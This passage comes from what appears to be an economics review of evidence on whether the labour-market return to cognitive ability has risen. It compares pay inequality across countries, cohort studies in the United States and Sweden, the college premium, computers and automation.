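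It is also uncertain whether growth caused the high returns. Measuring growth before pay makes it less likely that the returns caused the growth, but a third factor could have caused both. In countries that developed quickly, such as Korea and Singapore, young adults are far more numerate than their parents. This gap also predicted high returns, but not once the researchers controlled for growth, unions and public employment.

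### Why American pay is more unequal

Pay and test scores are both more unequal in the United States than in most rich countries, so wider differences in ability might explain the wider differences in pay. Blau and Kahn (2004), in *Do Cognitive Test Scores Explain Higher U.S. Wage Inequality?*, tested this explanation in nine countries, using scores from a predecessor of PIAAC that tested adults between 1994 and 1998. They calculated how much of the extra American pay inequality came from the wider spread of scores and how much came from "labour market prices", the amounts that employers pay for schooling, age and test scores together.

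| Workers and part of the pay scale | Due to the spread of scores | Due to prices | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bottom to middle | 6% | 38% | 26% |
| Men, middle to top | 8% | 50% | 64% |
| Women, bottom to middle | 13% | 28% | 53% |
| Women, middle to top | 3% | 55% | 38% |

*Share of the average gap in inequality between the United States and the eight other countries. "Bottom" and "top" are the 10th and 90th percentiles of pay. Differences in age and schooling make up the rest, which is negative for men in the upper half.*

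The spread of scores therefore explains little, and prices explain several times as much. However, only part of the price effect is a return to ability, because US employers also pay unusually well for education.

Devroye and Freeman (2000), in *Does Inequality in Skills Explain Inequality of Earnings Across Countries?*, compared the United States with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Giving Americans a European spread of test scores would close about 7% of the gap in earnings inequality, while paying them at European rates for all their measured characteristics would close 34%. They also sorted a large American sample into more than 3,100 groups with practically identical scores. Earnings within those groups were still more unequal than earnings among all workers in any of the three European countries. Some of this inequality may reflect how much people worked, since the American figures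 are for yearly earnings, but differences in measured ability cannot be the cause.

Immigration makes American abilities look more unequal than they are. A third of the Americans in the lowest fifth of scores were immigrants, who took the test in English. Immigrants earned about 8% to 12% more than natives with the same score, which suggests that the test understated their ability at work. Excluding immigrants narrowed the spread of American scores considerably but hardly changed the spread of earnings.

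*Policies, skills and earnings* finds evidence for the opposite view. It matches the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 2000 with the earnings of the same generation 12 years later, and finds that unequal skills account for a significant part of unequal earnings. But countries with unequal skills may have unequal pay for other reasons. Devroye and Freeman found a strong link between unequal skills and unequal pay across countries, but a much weaker one across American states, where institutions differ less. They concluded that most of the international link was spurious.

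#### Scarcity or institutions?

The price of skill could be high in America because skilled people are scarce there, or because weak unions and low minimum wages leave pay to the market. Broecke and colleagues examined both explanations in 22 countries. Like Blau and Kahn, they found that the spread of skills explained almost none of America's higher inequality, while the price of skill explained nearly a third. But they argued that high prices don't prove that institutions are responsible. When skill levels were defined so that the average country's workforce split into equal thirds, 46% of American workers had low skills and only 25% had high skills. American industry also employed relatively many managers and professionals.

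Scarcity of this kind predicted 29% of the variation between countries in how unequal pay was in the upper half of the scale, but none in the lower half. The relationship in the upper half weakened but did not disappear when Broecke and colleagues controlled for institutions.

Institutions explained the variation at least as well. Adding only the share of workers covered by collective agreements raised the variation explained from 29% to 81% in the upper half and from zero to 41% in the lower half. A union agreement often sets one rate for a job, so two clerks on the same grade earn the same even if one is much quicker with figures. The average return to test scores in Blau and Kahn's data was about 9 log points, and a country with Sweden's coverage of 89% would have a return about 3 log points lower than one with Switzerland's 50%.

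Minimum wages mostly affect the bottom of the pay scale. In the comparison by Broecke and colleagues, higher minimum wages were associated with less inequality between the lowest-paid workers and those in the middle. Hanushek and colleagues found no systematic relationship between minimum wages and the return to numeracy. These findings are compatible because a minimum wage raises the pay of the lowest earners without changing how much a numerate engineer earns compared with an average one.

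These findings are correlations across about twenty countries, and the countries with strong unions also tend to have large public sectors and generous unemployment benefits. Causation could even run the other way, if workers with similar skills find it easier to agree on similar pay.

These surveys give little sign that agreed wages price less able workers out of jobs in Europe, causing unemployment where America has low pay. Broecke and colleagues found that low-skilled people's chances of having a job, relative to those of high-skilled people, were not much better in America than elsewhere. Devroye and Freeman report that Germans with and without jobs had similar scores, while the difference in America was large.

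PIAAC records pay before tax, so these comparisons leave out any redistribution through taxes and public spending. A country can have a high return to ability and still have fairly equal household incomes if it taxes high earners heavily and spends the money on everyone else.

Swedish and American firms use much the same computers, but in PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, the wage return to numeracy is more than twice as high in the United States as in Sweden. Technology could still have raised the return in both countries, but such a wide gap suggests that its effect on pay depends heavily on who negotiates wages.

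### National test averages and national income

Some writers extend the argument from individuals to whole countries. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen assigned an average IQ to each of 185 countries, found that it correlated closely with national income, and argued that intelligence was a major cause of wealth.

Lynn and Vanhanen's data were very poor. They had test results for only 81 of the countries and estimated the rest from their neighbours. Many of the samples were small, old or unrepresentative, and critics traced the figure for Equatorial Guinea to a few dozen children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and estimated the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at about 80, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wicherts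 and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

Better samples would not show whether higher IQ raises national income or higher income raises IQ. Rich countries can afford longer schooling, better food and better control of childhood disease, all of which raise IQ scores. In many industrialising countries, average IQ rose by roughly three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. One would therefore expect income and IQ to be correlated even if IQ had no effect on income.

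Hanushek and Woessmann make a stronger version of the argument. They use international school tests of mathematics and science, which have proper samples, and try to explain growth instead of the level of income. Across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, those with average scores one SD higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, enough to more than double income over 40 years. Years of schooling predicted growth much less well. They present this as evidence about what schools teach, not about innate intelligence.

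They also looked at immigrants in the United States, who all work in the same economy. Immigrants from countries with high test scores earned more if they had gone to school in their home country, but not if they had gone to school in America. This is good evidence that schooling produces skills that employers pay for. The estimate for growth is less reliable, because many of the tests were taken late in the period of growth they are meant to explain. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in later years and found a much weaker relationship.

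In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that IQ has a modest effect on a person's own pay and a much larger effect on everyone else's. One more IQ point is associated with about 1% more pay for an individual, while one more point in the national average is associated with about 6% more income per person. Jones suggests that people with high scores save more, cooperate more readily and vote for better policies, which also benefits others. The larger figure could equally come from factors that raise both income and test scores, such as honest government and decent schools.

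Under either explanation, a national average cannot show what the market pays for an individual's ability. Suppose that

log pay = p × A + q × N + u

where A is a worker's own ability, N is the average ability in the country, and u is everything else. Comparing workers in one country gives p, because N is the same for all of them. Comparing countries gives p + q, along with any national advantages that happen to go with high scores. On Jones's figures, a gap of 15 IQ points is worth about 16% more pay between two people in the same country and about 140% more income between two countries. Murray's claim is about p. A technology that raised q would make high-scoring countries richer, but inside each country the cleverest workers would be no further ahead of their colleagues than before.

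## Whether the return to cognitive ability has risen

People with higher cognitive ability earn more in every country with good data, but Murray's forecast also depends on the reward for ability continuing to grow. Few surveys from different dates have comparable tests and workers of similar age. Surveys that meet both conditions suggest that the reward rose until the mid-1980s, but they give conflicting results for later years.

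### Why following one generation misleads

As Strenze's pooled studies showed, the link between test scores and income strengthens until people reach their late thirties. A researcher who followed Americans born in 1960 from age 28 in 1988 to age 38 in 1998 would therefore have seen the return to ability rise even if employers had not changed what they paid for it.

*Understanding the Role of Cognitive Ability in Accounting for the Recent Rise* makes this objection to all the early research on whether a rising return to ability explained the growing college premium. A second problem is that able people stay in school so consistently that the data include no one with certain combinations of ability and education. Researchers had filled these gaps by assuming straight-line relationships, which did not fit the data.

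Comparing people of the same age in different years avoids the confusion between age and time but creates other difficulties. Lochner, Park and Shin (2025), in *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S*, break the result of such a comparison into parts:

estimated return = market return × skill growth × test reliability

Skill growth is above 1 if teenagers with high scores pull further ahead before researchers observe their pay, and below 1 if the others catch up. Reliability, as before, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real skill.

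If employers pay 15 log points for a given difference in skill, skill growth is 1.2 and reliability is 0.83, the estimate is 14.9. If the next generation takes a noisier test, with a reliability of 0.70, the estimate drops to 12.6 even though employers pay the same for skill. Skill growth may also change between generations. Between the ages of 17 and 26, members of the NLSY97 gained nearly three times as much experience in sales jobs as members of the NLSY79, and 54% more in professional jobs.

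### The rise up to the mid-1980s

Murnane, Willett and Levy (1995), in *The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination*, compared the pay of American high-school seniors from the classes of 1972 and 1980 when they were about 24, in 1978 and 1986. Both classes had taken the same test of basic mathematics, and scores were more strongly related to pay in the later class.

*The Growing Importance of Cognitive Skills in Wage Determination* (Harvard Graduate School of Education, 1995) compares people who went straight from school to work having mastered fractions, decimals and line graphs with those who did so with a weak grasp of them.

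| | Class of 1972, paid in 1978 | Class of 1980, paid in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $0.48 | $1.14 |
| Women | $0.78 | $1.48 |

*Extra hourly pay at 24 for mastery of basic mathematics, in 1988 dollars.*

The gap more than doubled for men and nearly doubled for women. These workers had not gone on to college, so college degrees can't explain the change. Among women in the full samples, the growing reward for cognitive skills accounted for all of the increase in the pay premium for education after high school.

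A test of fractions mostly separates weak students from average ones, so the finding fits Herrnstein's worry about workers who lack the minimum ability for new jobs better than Murray's interest in the people at the top. The finding also depends on the men's age when their pay is measured. Their mathematics scores did not predict their pay at 20, perhaps because employers need a few years to find out which workers are good.

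The result for men is less certain than the result for women. Marks (2023), in *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?*, notes that a later analysis of the same two surveys found a larger percentage effect for men in the older survey. Marks also cites estimates that show a rise for both sexes. In these estimates, each additional standard deviation of mathematics ability was associated with about 2% more pay in 1978, and with 5% more for men and 7.5% more for women by 1987.

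Marks went further back and compared incomes at age 29 in Project Talent and the NLSY79. Project Talent tested about 440,000 American high-school students, nearly all born between 1941 and 1945, and asked about their earnings in the early 1970s, when they were 29. An extra SD of ability was associated with about 8 log points more income in Project Talent and 34 in the NLSY79. Among people with equal schooling and similar parents, the figures were zero and 24.

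A fourfold rise in under twenty years is hard to believe. Only 22.6% of the Project Talent students answered the follow-up, and the survey measured income with fewer questions. The correlation between ability and log income, which doesn't depend on how unequal incomes are, rose less, from 0.14 to 0.31. Income also depends on how many weeks people worked, so some of the change may not reflect a change in the return to ability. The direction of the change is more credible than its size, and it matches Murnane and colleagues' findings for the following years.

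### A fall between two generations

The best-known comparison for later years is between the NLSY79 and the NLSY97, whose members were born between 1980 and 1984. *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts* (Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa, 2024) reports that both Castex and Dechter (2014) and Deming (2017) found a lower return to AFQT scores in the later cohort. According to Lochner and colleagues, the return fell by roughly half in Deming's estimates.

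Deming focused mainly on social skills and found a much greater return to them in the 2000s than in the mid-1980s and 1990s. In Deming's model, workers on a team trade tasks so that each does what they are best at, and social skill makes this trading easier. Employment and pay grew fastest in jobs that required both mathematics and social skill, while jobs that required a lot of mathematics but little social contact shrank as a share of employment.

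The evidence on social skills is weaker than that on test scores because the two surveys asked different questions about social skills. Deming used self-reported sociability for the older generation and questions about extraversion for the younger. If the later questions capture social skill better, the estimated return would rise without any change in the labour market. Lochner and colleagues point out that giving both measures the same standard deviation does not solve this problem.

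According to Hellerstein and colleagues, Catherine Weinberger's *The Increasing Complementarity between Cognitive and Social Skills* (2014) found that the return to mathematics scores had risen rather than fallen. Weinberger compared the high-school seniors of 1972 and 1992 seven years after they left school, so the pay data come from about 1979 and 1999. Murnane and colleagues also started from the class of 1972, so Weinberger may have found the same increase they did, lasting until 1999 with little or no further rise after 1986.

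Hellerstein and colleagues extended the comparison to people who were seniors in about 2004. Between the classes of 1992 and 2004, the return to one SD of mathematics score rose from 6.3 to 7.3 log points for white men and from 12.9 to 14.4 for white women. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, and the margin of error is so wide that the men's return could have halved or nearly doubled.

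### What happens when the scores stay the same

Hellerstein and colleagues also reworked the NLSY comparison, using hourly pay between the ages of 25 and 39. The older generation was in that age range from roughly 1982 to 2003, and the younger from 2005 onwards.

For white men, the coefficient on AFQT score falls from 0.677 in the older generation to 0.464 in the younger. The logarithm of pay has been multiplied by 100, so one more AFQT point went with about 0.7% more pay in the older generation. Without that scaling, 0.677 would mean that a single point nearly doubled a man's pay. Multiplying the coefficients by the standard deviation of the scores makes them comparable with other estimates in the literature.

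| | Per point, NLSY79 | Per point, NLSY97 | Per SD, NLSY79 | Per SD, NLSY97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.677 | 0.464 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| White women | 0.830 | 0.789 | 21.6 | 20.7 |

*All figures are in log points of hourly pay.*

The return fell by almost a third for white men and hardly changed for white women. Among people with equal schooling it fell more, from 0.404 to 0.161 per point for men and from 0.437 to 0.315 for women. The part of the return that comes with extra education, which is the difference between the two sets of estimates, grew slightly for both sexes. Able people in the younger generation seem to have gained more through their qualifications and less in other ways.

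The average white man in the younger generation also scored slightly higher than in the older one, but the lowest scores were lower and fewer men scored a little below average. Hellerstein and colleagues asked how much of the fall in the return to cognitive ability came from these changes in scores.

Their method uses a property of the straight line that researchers fit through scores and pay. The slope of that line is a weighted average of all the small slopes between one score and the next. The weight on each step is proportional to

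share of people below × share above × difference between the average scores of the two groups

when the steps are the same size. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on scores, not on pay.

Imagine a test with only three possible scores, low, middle and high, one step apart.

| | Older generation | Younger generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share with low, middle and high scores | 10%, 60%, 30% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
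| Extra pay from low to middle | 12 log points | 0 |
| Extra pay from middle to high | 12 log points | 18 log points |
| Weight on the lower step | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weight on the upper step | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 12 | 9 |

In the older generation, 10% of people are below the lower step and 90% are above it. The two groups' average scores differ by 1.33 steps, so the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.33 = 0.12. The product for the upper step is 0.24. Dividing each product by their sum gives weights of one third for the lower step and two thirds for the upper step.

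The fitted return has fallen from 12 to 9. If the younger generation had the older one's weights but kept its own pay, the fitted return would be (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 18) = 12, the same as for the older generation.

Much the same thing happened with the real data for white men. Using the older generation's weights raised the younger generation's coefficient from 0.464 to 0.689, practically the same as the older generation's 0.677. For white women, the same adjustment lowered the younger generation's coefficient from 0.789 to 0.702, so a negligible fall between generations became a modest one.

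Hellerstein and colleagues conclude that the changing distribution of scores explains the fall for white men, but this depends on which generation's weights one uses. In the three-score example, giving both generations the younger one's weights leaves the older slope at 12 and the younger at 9, so the slope still falls. The same would probably happen with the real data. Pay rose with scores in nearly a straight line among white men in the NLSY79, and a straight line has the same slope under any weights, so the coefficient for these men would stay near 0.677 while the younger men's remained 0.464. Hellerstein and colleagues give the formula for this alternative but base their conclusion on the older generation's weights.

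The exercise is more informative about where in the range of scores the return changed. For white men in the younger generation, pay hardly rose with scores between about the 5th and 20th percentiles, or around the median. The average slope under the old weights did not fall, so pay must have risen more steeply than before in other parts of the range. For white women, the return shrank in the top quarter of scores, where it had been growing steeper in the older generation. This fits poorly with the idea that a cognitive elite is pulling away.

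#### Can the two tests be compared?

The older generation took the AFQT on paper, while the younger took it on a computer that gave harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. To match scores from the two versions, the military psychologist Daniel Segall had randomly assigned about 18,400 applicants to one or the other. Altonji and colleagues used Segall's results, then adjusted for age by assuming that people keep the same rank as they grow up, so someone at the 25th percentile at age 20 would also have been at the 25th percentile at 16.

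Even after the adjustment, the two generations differ in when they took the test. Some members of the NLSY79 had already been to college, which tends to inflate the estimated return, while members of the NLSY97 were 12 to 18. This difference alone could explain part of the apparent fall in the return.

Hellerstein and colleagues argue that test errors did not cause the fall, because such errors should have affected men and women alike, and because mathematics scores from other surveys also show a smaller share of people in the lower middle of the range. However, those surveys do not show the growing number of very low scores, and the estimated errors for low scorers in the NLSY97 are oddly large. Errors in test scores flatten the measured relationship between scores and pay, and among men that relationship was flattest for low scorers.

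Scores may also have responded to pay. The NLSY97 generation grew up when less educated workers' pay was falling and the rewards for education were rising. Parents who could afford it had more reason to invest in their children's learning, while others may have been unable to pay even the initial cost. Hellerstein and colleagues simulated this by raising the return to skill from 0.20 to 0.21 and preventing 5% of people from investing. The simulated skill distribution developed a longer tail at the bottom and had fewer people in the lower middle, as the real score distribution did. If so, holding the scores fixed removes one of the effects of a rising return.

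### Pay advantages that fade

The newest American estimates do not use test scores. Lochner and colleagues studied pay differences among men with the same education, experience and race. Economists often attribute these differences to "unobserved skill". Part of any such difference is luck, but a man who earns more because he is better at his work should still earn more many years later. How much more depends on what employers pay for the skill.

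Suppose a group of men earned 40 log points more than similar men in 1980, and half of that gap was due to luck. By 1986 the part due to luck has disappeared, so they earn 20 points more. If the gap is only 10 points in 1996 and their advantage in skill has not changed, the return to their skill has halved since 1986.

Lochner and colleagues estimated the return to unobserved skill for 3,766 men in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, using pay from 1970 to 2012. The return was fairly stable until the mid-1980s and then fell by roughly half, mostly in the late 1980s and the 1990s. It fell for men with and without college education, and tax records gave similar results. Pay still became more unequal among similar men because, on these estimates, the differences in their skills grew over their careers.

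A fall of this size would be strong evidence against Murray if the skill in question were cognitive ability, but there is little reason to think it mostly is. In a separate survey of older men, scores on a word-recall test correlated at only 0.07 with the part of pay that education, experience and race do not explain. Unobserved skill could include leadership or knowledge of a trade.

The method also assumes that men who were highly skilled several years ago do not systematically gain or lose skill relative to others. Lochner and colleagues support this assumption with the recall scores, which were roughly consistent with it. But memory does not go out of date as knowledge of a machine or a programming language can. If computers made well-paid men's know-how obsolete in the 1990s, their lead in pay would have shrunk just as it would if the return to skill had fallen.

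### Sweden's unchanged tests

Swedish conscription records are better suited to the question. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2022) linked them to wages from 1992 to 2013. The return to cognitive skill was fairly stable, though it fell modestly in the 2000s. The return to non-cognitive skill, which in these records means teamwork and leadership, roughly doubled.

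*The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version, describes the data more fully. The main analysis compares men aged 38 to 42 in every year. A psychologist rated each conscript's non-cognitive skill after a 25-minute interview, using the same procedure throughout. In the private sector, one more SD of non-cognitive skill was associated with about 7% more pay in 1992 and 14% more in 2013. About half of the increase reflected pay differences between occupations.

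Edin and colleagues also calculated how much the changing returns contributed to pay inequality between 1995 and 2010.

| | Best-paid to worst-paid tenth | Best-paid tenth to middle | Middle to worst-paid tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change in the gap | +9.3 | +4.7 | +4.6 |
| Due to the return to cognitive skill | −1.9 | −3.2 | +1.3 |
| Due to the return to non-cognitive skill | +4.0 | +2.9 | +1.1 |

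*Log points. The gaps run between the 90th, 50th and 10th percentiles of pay. Other changes account for the remainder.*

The rising return to non-cognitive skill accounts for 43% of the growth in inequality. Changes in the return to cognitive skill would have reduced inequality by themselves, because they narrowed the gap between the top and the middle more than they widened the gap between the middle and the bottom. Murray acknowledged that other qualities matter more than IQ in some jobs, and in Sweden those qualities were gaining value while IQ was not.

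Earnings inequality among men grew by almost the same amount in Sweden, Britain and the United States between 1983 and 2003, so Sweden's strong unions did not keep pay differences there fixed. The absence of women from the Swedish data is a bigger limitation than the unions, especially since the American results differ by sex.

#### Reasoning and vocabulary

A single cognitive score could hide opposite trends in different abilities. In *Labor Market Returns and the Evolution of Cognitive Skills*, Hermo, Päällysaho and colleagues (2022) used the conscription tests to measure logical reasoning and vocabulary separately for men born between 1962 and 1975. They estimated how much more men earned over their lifetimes for each additional percentile on one test, holding their score on the other constant.

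The return to reasoning fell from 0.48 log points per percentile for the oldest men to 0.40 for the youngest, and the return to vocabulary fell from 0.16 to 0.09. The return to reasoning was therefore three times the return to vocabulary for the oldest men and more than four times for the youngest, although a given lead in reasoning brought the youngest men a smaller pay advantage.

Meanwhile reasoning scores rose by 4.4 percentile points and vocabulary scores fell by 2.9. Rising test scores in rich countries are known as the Flynn effect. Hermo and colleagues estimate that 37% of the Swedish increase in reasoning happened because families and schools responded to the changing rewards for the two skills. Most of the rest would be an increase in supply from other causes, such as better health, so the return to reasoning could have fallen even if demand for it held steady or grew.

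Hermo and colleagues report that Markussen and Røed's *Economic mobility under pressure* found a similar decline in Norway in the return to men's scores on military tests.

### When and for whom the return rose

Arranged by the years in which people earned the money, the results disagree less than they first seem to.

| Years of pay compared | People | Skill | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
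| Early 1970s and 1986–93 | Americans aged 29 | General ability | Rise of uncertain size |
| 1978 and 1986 | Americans aged 24 | Basic mathematics | Rise, more secure for women |
| About 1979 and 1999 | Americans seven years out of school | Mathematics | Rise |
| 1982–2003 and 2005 onwards | White American men aged 25–39 | AFQT | Fall of a third, or none after reweighting |
| 1982–2003 and 2005 onwards | White American women aged 25–39 | AFQT | Little change, or a modest fall after reweighting |
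| 1992 to 2013 | Swedish men aged 38–42 | Overall cognitive score | Stable, then a modest fall |
| 1992 to 2013 | Swedish men aged 38–42 | Teamwork and leadership | Roughly doubled |

Murray was probably right in 1998 that the market value of IQ had increased in recent decades, at least in the United States. The increase seems to have happened mainly before 1990. The evidence does not support the forecast that it would continue, because no comparison of hourly pay that starts after the mid-1980s shows a clear rise in the return to cognitive ability as a whole.

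Data on annual income partly support Murray. Marks (2023) cites results in which one more SD of ability was associated with 11% more income in the NLSY79 and 21% more in the NLSY97, after controlling for parents, education and occupation, but the simple correlation between ability and income rose only from 0.38 to 0.41. Income depends on how much people work as well as on their hourly pay, so both sets of results could be correct if less able people were working fewer hours than before. The income gap would then have widened because less able people had lost work, not because employers paid more for ability.

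For white American men, the lower return also means ability contributes less to inequality in hourly pay. By the formula in the first section, a return of 0.196 per SD contributes 0.038 to the variance of log pay, and a return of 0.138 contributes 0.019. Even if the reweighted estimates are right and the underlying return did not change, the return cannot explain why pay became more unequal.

These comparisons cannot yet cover generative AI, because the Swedish wage data end in 2013 and the family survey data in 2012. The US government is planning a new generation of the NLSY, but it will be many years before its members have adult careers to study.

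## Wage gaps, computers and automation since 1980

Few surveys contain test scores, but wage records cover tens of thousands of workers a year and begin before the first office computers. They show which workers' pay rose or fell relative to others' as machines changed. A major limitation for Murray's purposes is that they record schooling and occupation but almost never ability.

### The race between education and technology

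Research on this question has followed the approach Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy used in 1992 to study American pay data from 1963 to 1987. The college premium rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose again in the 1980s. Katz and Murphy fitted the supply-and-demand formula to these changes, assuming that demand for graduates grew at a constant rate. They estimated that rising demand alone raised the premium by about 3.3 log points a year, while each 1% increase in the relative supply of graduates lowered it by about 0.7 log points.

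If the relative supply grows by 5% a year, roughly its rate in the 1970s, the premium falls by about 0.2 points a year. If it grows by only 2.5%, roughly the 1980s rate, the premium rises by about 1.5 points a year. The premium can therefore fall in one decade and rise sharply in the next even when the trend in technology is steady.

Claudia Goldin and Katz extended the analysis to most of the twentieth century in their book *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). They had already reported the main result in *Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure* (2007). Technology had favoured educated workers for at least a century, but pay gaps narrowed between 1915 and 1980 because the supply of educated workers grew faster than demand for them. The gaps widened after 1980 because supply growth slowed, not because demand grew unusually fast.

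Growth in Americans' schooling slowed sharply. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, reports that Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling at age 30 than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. Those born in 1993 had only 1.1 years more than those born in 1951. When Katz compares the period after 1980 with the four decades before it, slower growth in the supply of educated workers accounts for about three quarters of the change in pay-gap trends, and faster growth in demand for them accounts for one quarter. On this account, technology put steady pressure on pay gaps throughout, and the change around 1980 came mostly from the slower growth in schooling.

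Goldin and Katz also measured how the reward for each stage of education changed.

| Stage of education | 1980 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| School, up to 12 years | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| College | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| Postgraduate study | 7.3 | 14.2 |

*Extra hourly pay for one more year of study, in log points.*

At these rates, four years of college was associated with 36% more pay in 1980 and 68% more in 2005. To estimate how much this increase contributed to inequality, Goldin and Katz recalculated 1980 wages using 2005 returns to schooling, and 2005 wages using 1980 returns, then averaged the two results. They estimated that higher returns to schooling accounted for 65% of the growth in the variance of log hourly pay.

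In Katz's update, rising returns to education explain 75% of the increase in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33% of the increase between 2000 and 2023. A model based on the supply of and demand for education fit the US data well until about 2015. The model predicts that the college premium should have kept rising after that, but it has been flat. Wage inequality has narrowed modestly over the same period, though it is still high by historical standards. Katz tentatively lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons for the mismatch between the model and the data since the pandemic.

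The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* rules out faster growth in the supply of graduates as the explanation for the plateau, because supply grew at a similar pace in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, and in the 2010s, when it was not. Employers may instead have found it easier to replace graduates with other workers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 the great crash of the economists* (2025), which criticises Katz, treats the disappointing premium as evidence against skill-biased technical change itself. That seems too strong, because the formula gives a flat premium whenever demand and supply grow at the same rate. The model's failure to predict the premium correctly is more damaging.

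### Timing, minimum wages and unions

David Card and John DiNardo made the best-known case against the technological explanation in 2002. Much of the rise in wage inequality came in the early 1980s, when few workers had a computer on their desk (IBM's first personal computer went on sale in August 1981). Inequality grew more slowly in the 1990s, when computers and the internet spread through nearly every office. Card and DiNardo added that a general rise in the demand for skill does not explain why the college premium rose far more for young workers than for older ones, or why the pay gap between men and women narrowed.

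Goldin and Katz's own figures support part of the objection. The gap in hourly pay between the 90th and 10th percentiles widened by 18 log points between 1979 and 1987. After that, the gap between the top and the middle kept growing, but the gap between the middle and the bottom had shrunk by 4 log points by 2005.

Defenders of the technological account have two answers. The first is that inequality can jump without any burst of new technology if demand for skill grows steadily while growth in the supply of skilled workers slows. It will jump first among the young, because a slowdown in college-going affects them first. The second is that computers mainly replaced routine, middle-paid work, so after 1987 the middle lost ground to the top but not to the bottom. Both answers are reasonable, but the first relies on a trend that was already under way when factories switched to electricity. That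 trend is poor evidence that computers in particular raised the reward for skill.

The minimum wage and trade unions also weakened in the 1980s. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 until 1990, and inflation cut its purchasing power by about a third. Union membership in the private sector fell from about 20% of workers to 12% over the decade. DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux estimated in 1996 that the falling minimum wage explained roughly a quarter of the increase in the spread of men's wages between 1979 and 1988, and somewhat more for women.

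Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney replied in 2008 that the minimum wage had moved just as closely with the gap between middle and top earners, which it could hardly have affected much. Some of the correlation at the bottom may therefore be coincidental. But the minimum wage clearly affects low pay, and Katz notes that including it in the supply-and-demand model reduces the apparent slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s.

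The best evidence that demand shifted towards educated workers comes from hiring. Firms employed a growing proportion of these workers within the same industry, and even the same plant, while they were becoming more expensive. Weaker unions and a lower minimum wage make less educated workers cheaper, which by itself should have led firms to hire more of them.

### Weaker demand for cognitive work after 2000

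Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that demand for cognitive tasks began to fall around 2000, while the supply of graduates kept growing. Graduates took less skilled jobs, and pushed less educated workers into even less skilled jobs or out of work.

Their explanation treats cognitive work as an investment. A firm that adopts computers needs many people to design the systems and reorganise the work around them. A retailer might need twenty programmers to build a stock-control system but only five to maintain it. Demand for such workers booms while thousands of firms are building systems at once, and falls when most have finished, even though the computers are still useful. This resembles the older idea that ability earns most while people are adjusting to something new. It would also help explain why the return to AFQT scores looks lower for the generation that started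 work after 2000.

The college premium can hide a change like this. If graduates who can't find graduate jobs become sales assistants, and the people who would have been sales assistants take worse jobs, both groups earn less, but the ratio between their wages may barely change.

However, two recessions hit the United States in the decade after 2000, and their effects are hard to separate from a lasting fall in demand for cognitive skill. Deming found that jobs combining mathematics with social skill kept growing, so employers may have changed the kind of cognitive work they wanted. *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* concludes that weaker demand for advanced cognitive skills and the disappearance of middle-skilled jobs both contributed to the flat premium between 2010 and 2015. Katz still describes the slowdown of the 2000s as a puzzle.

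### Measuring task displacement

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure automation directly rather than inferring it from pay and labour supply. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated the share of each group's work automated since 1980.

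The estimate of a group's displacement combines the share of the group's pay that came from each industry in 1980, how far automation had cut that industry's labour share (the part of its income that goes to workers), and how much more likely the group was than others in the industry to do routine jobs. Suppose automation cuts the labour share in car making by 20%. If a group gets half its pay from car making and is 1.5 times as likely as others in the industry to do routine jobs, its displacement is 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% = 15%. If another group gets a tenth of its pay from car making and is half as likely as others there to do routine jobs, its displacement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20% = 1%.

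Acemoglu and Restrepo then compared these figures with changes in each group's pay up to 2016. Groups that lost more tasks had much worse wage growth, and this relationship accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure. It held after they controlled for declining unions and the growing market power of large firms. Because labour shares can fall for reasons other than automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo also isolated the part of the fall associated with industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery.

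This would mean that much of the college premium comes from machines replacing workers without degrees, rather than from machines making graduates more productive. Automation can also have large effects on wages while raising output only slightly. If a machine does a job for 5% less than a worker did, the worker loses the whole job even though the firm saves only 5% of what it cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

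The 50–70% refers to differences in average pay between the 500 groups, not to all inequality, because people of the same age, sex, education and origin still earn very different amounts. It also does not measure differences by intelligence. A group such as native-born men in their forties who left school at 18 contains people of every level of ability, and the method assigns all of them the same displacement.

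### Why the college premium is a poor measure of the reward for intelligence

The college premium can rise because colleges become better at attracting able students, even if what employers pay for ability does not change. Hendricks and Schoellman (2013), in *Student Abilities During the Expansion of US Education*, show how much better US colleges became at this. They collected more than two dozen studies, the earliest from just after the First World War, that recorded the test scores of high-school students who did and did not go on to college. Those who went to college ranked about 10 percentile points higher than those who did not among people born around 1900, and nearly 30 points higher among people born in the 1940s. Universities had begun to test applicants, and schools had begun to use test scores to steer pupils towards college or a trade.

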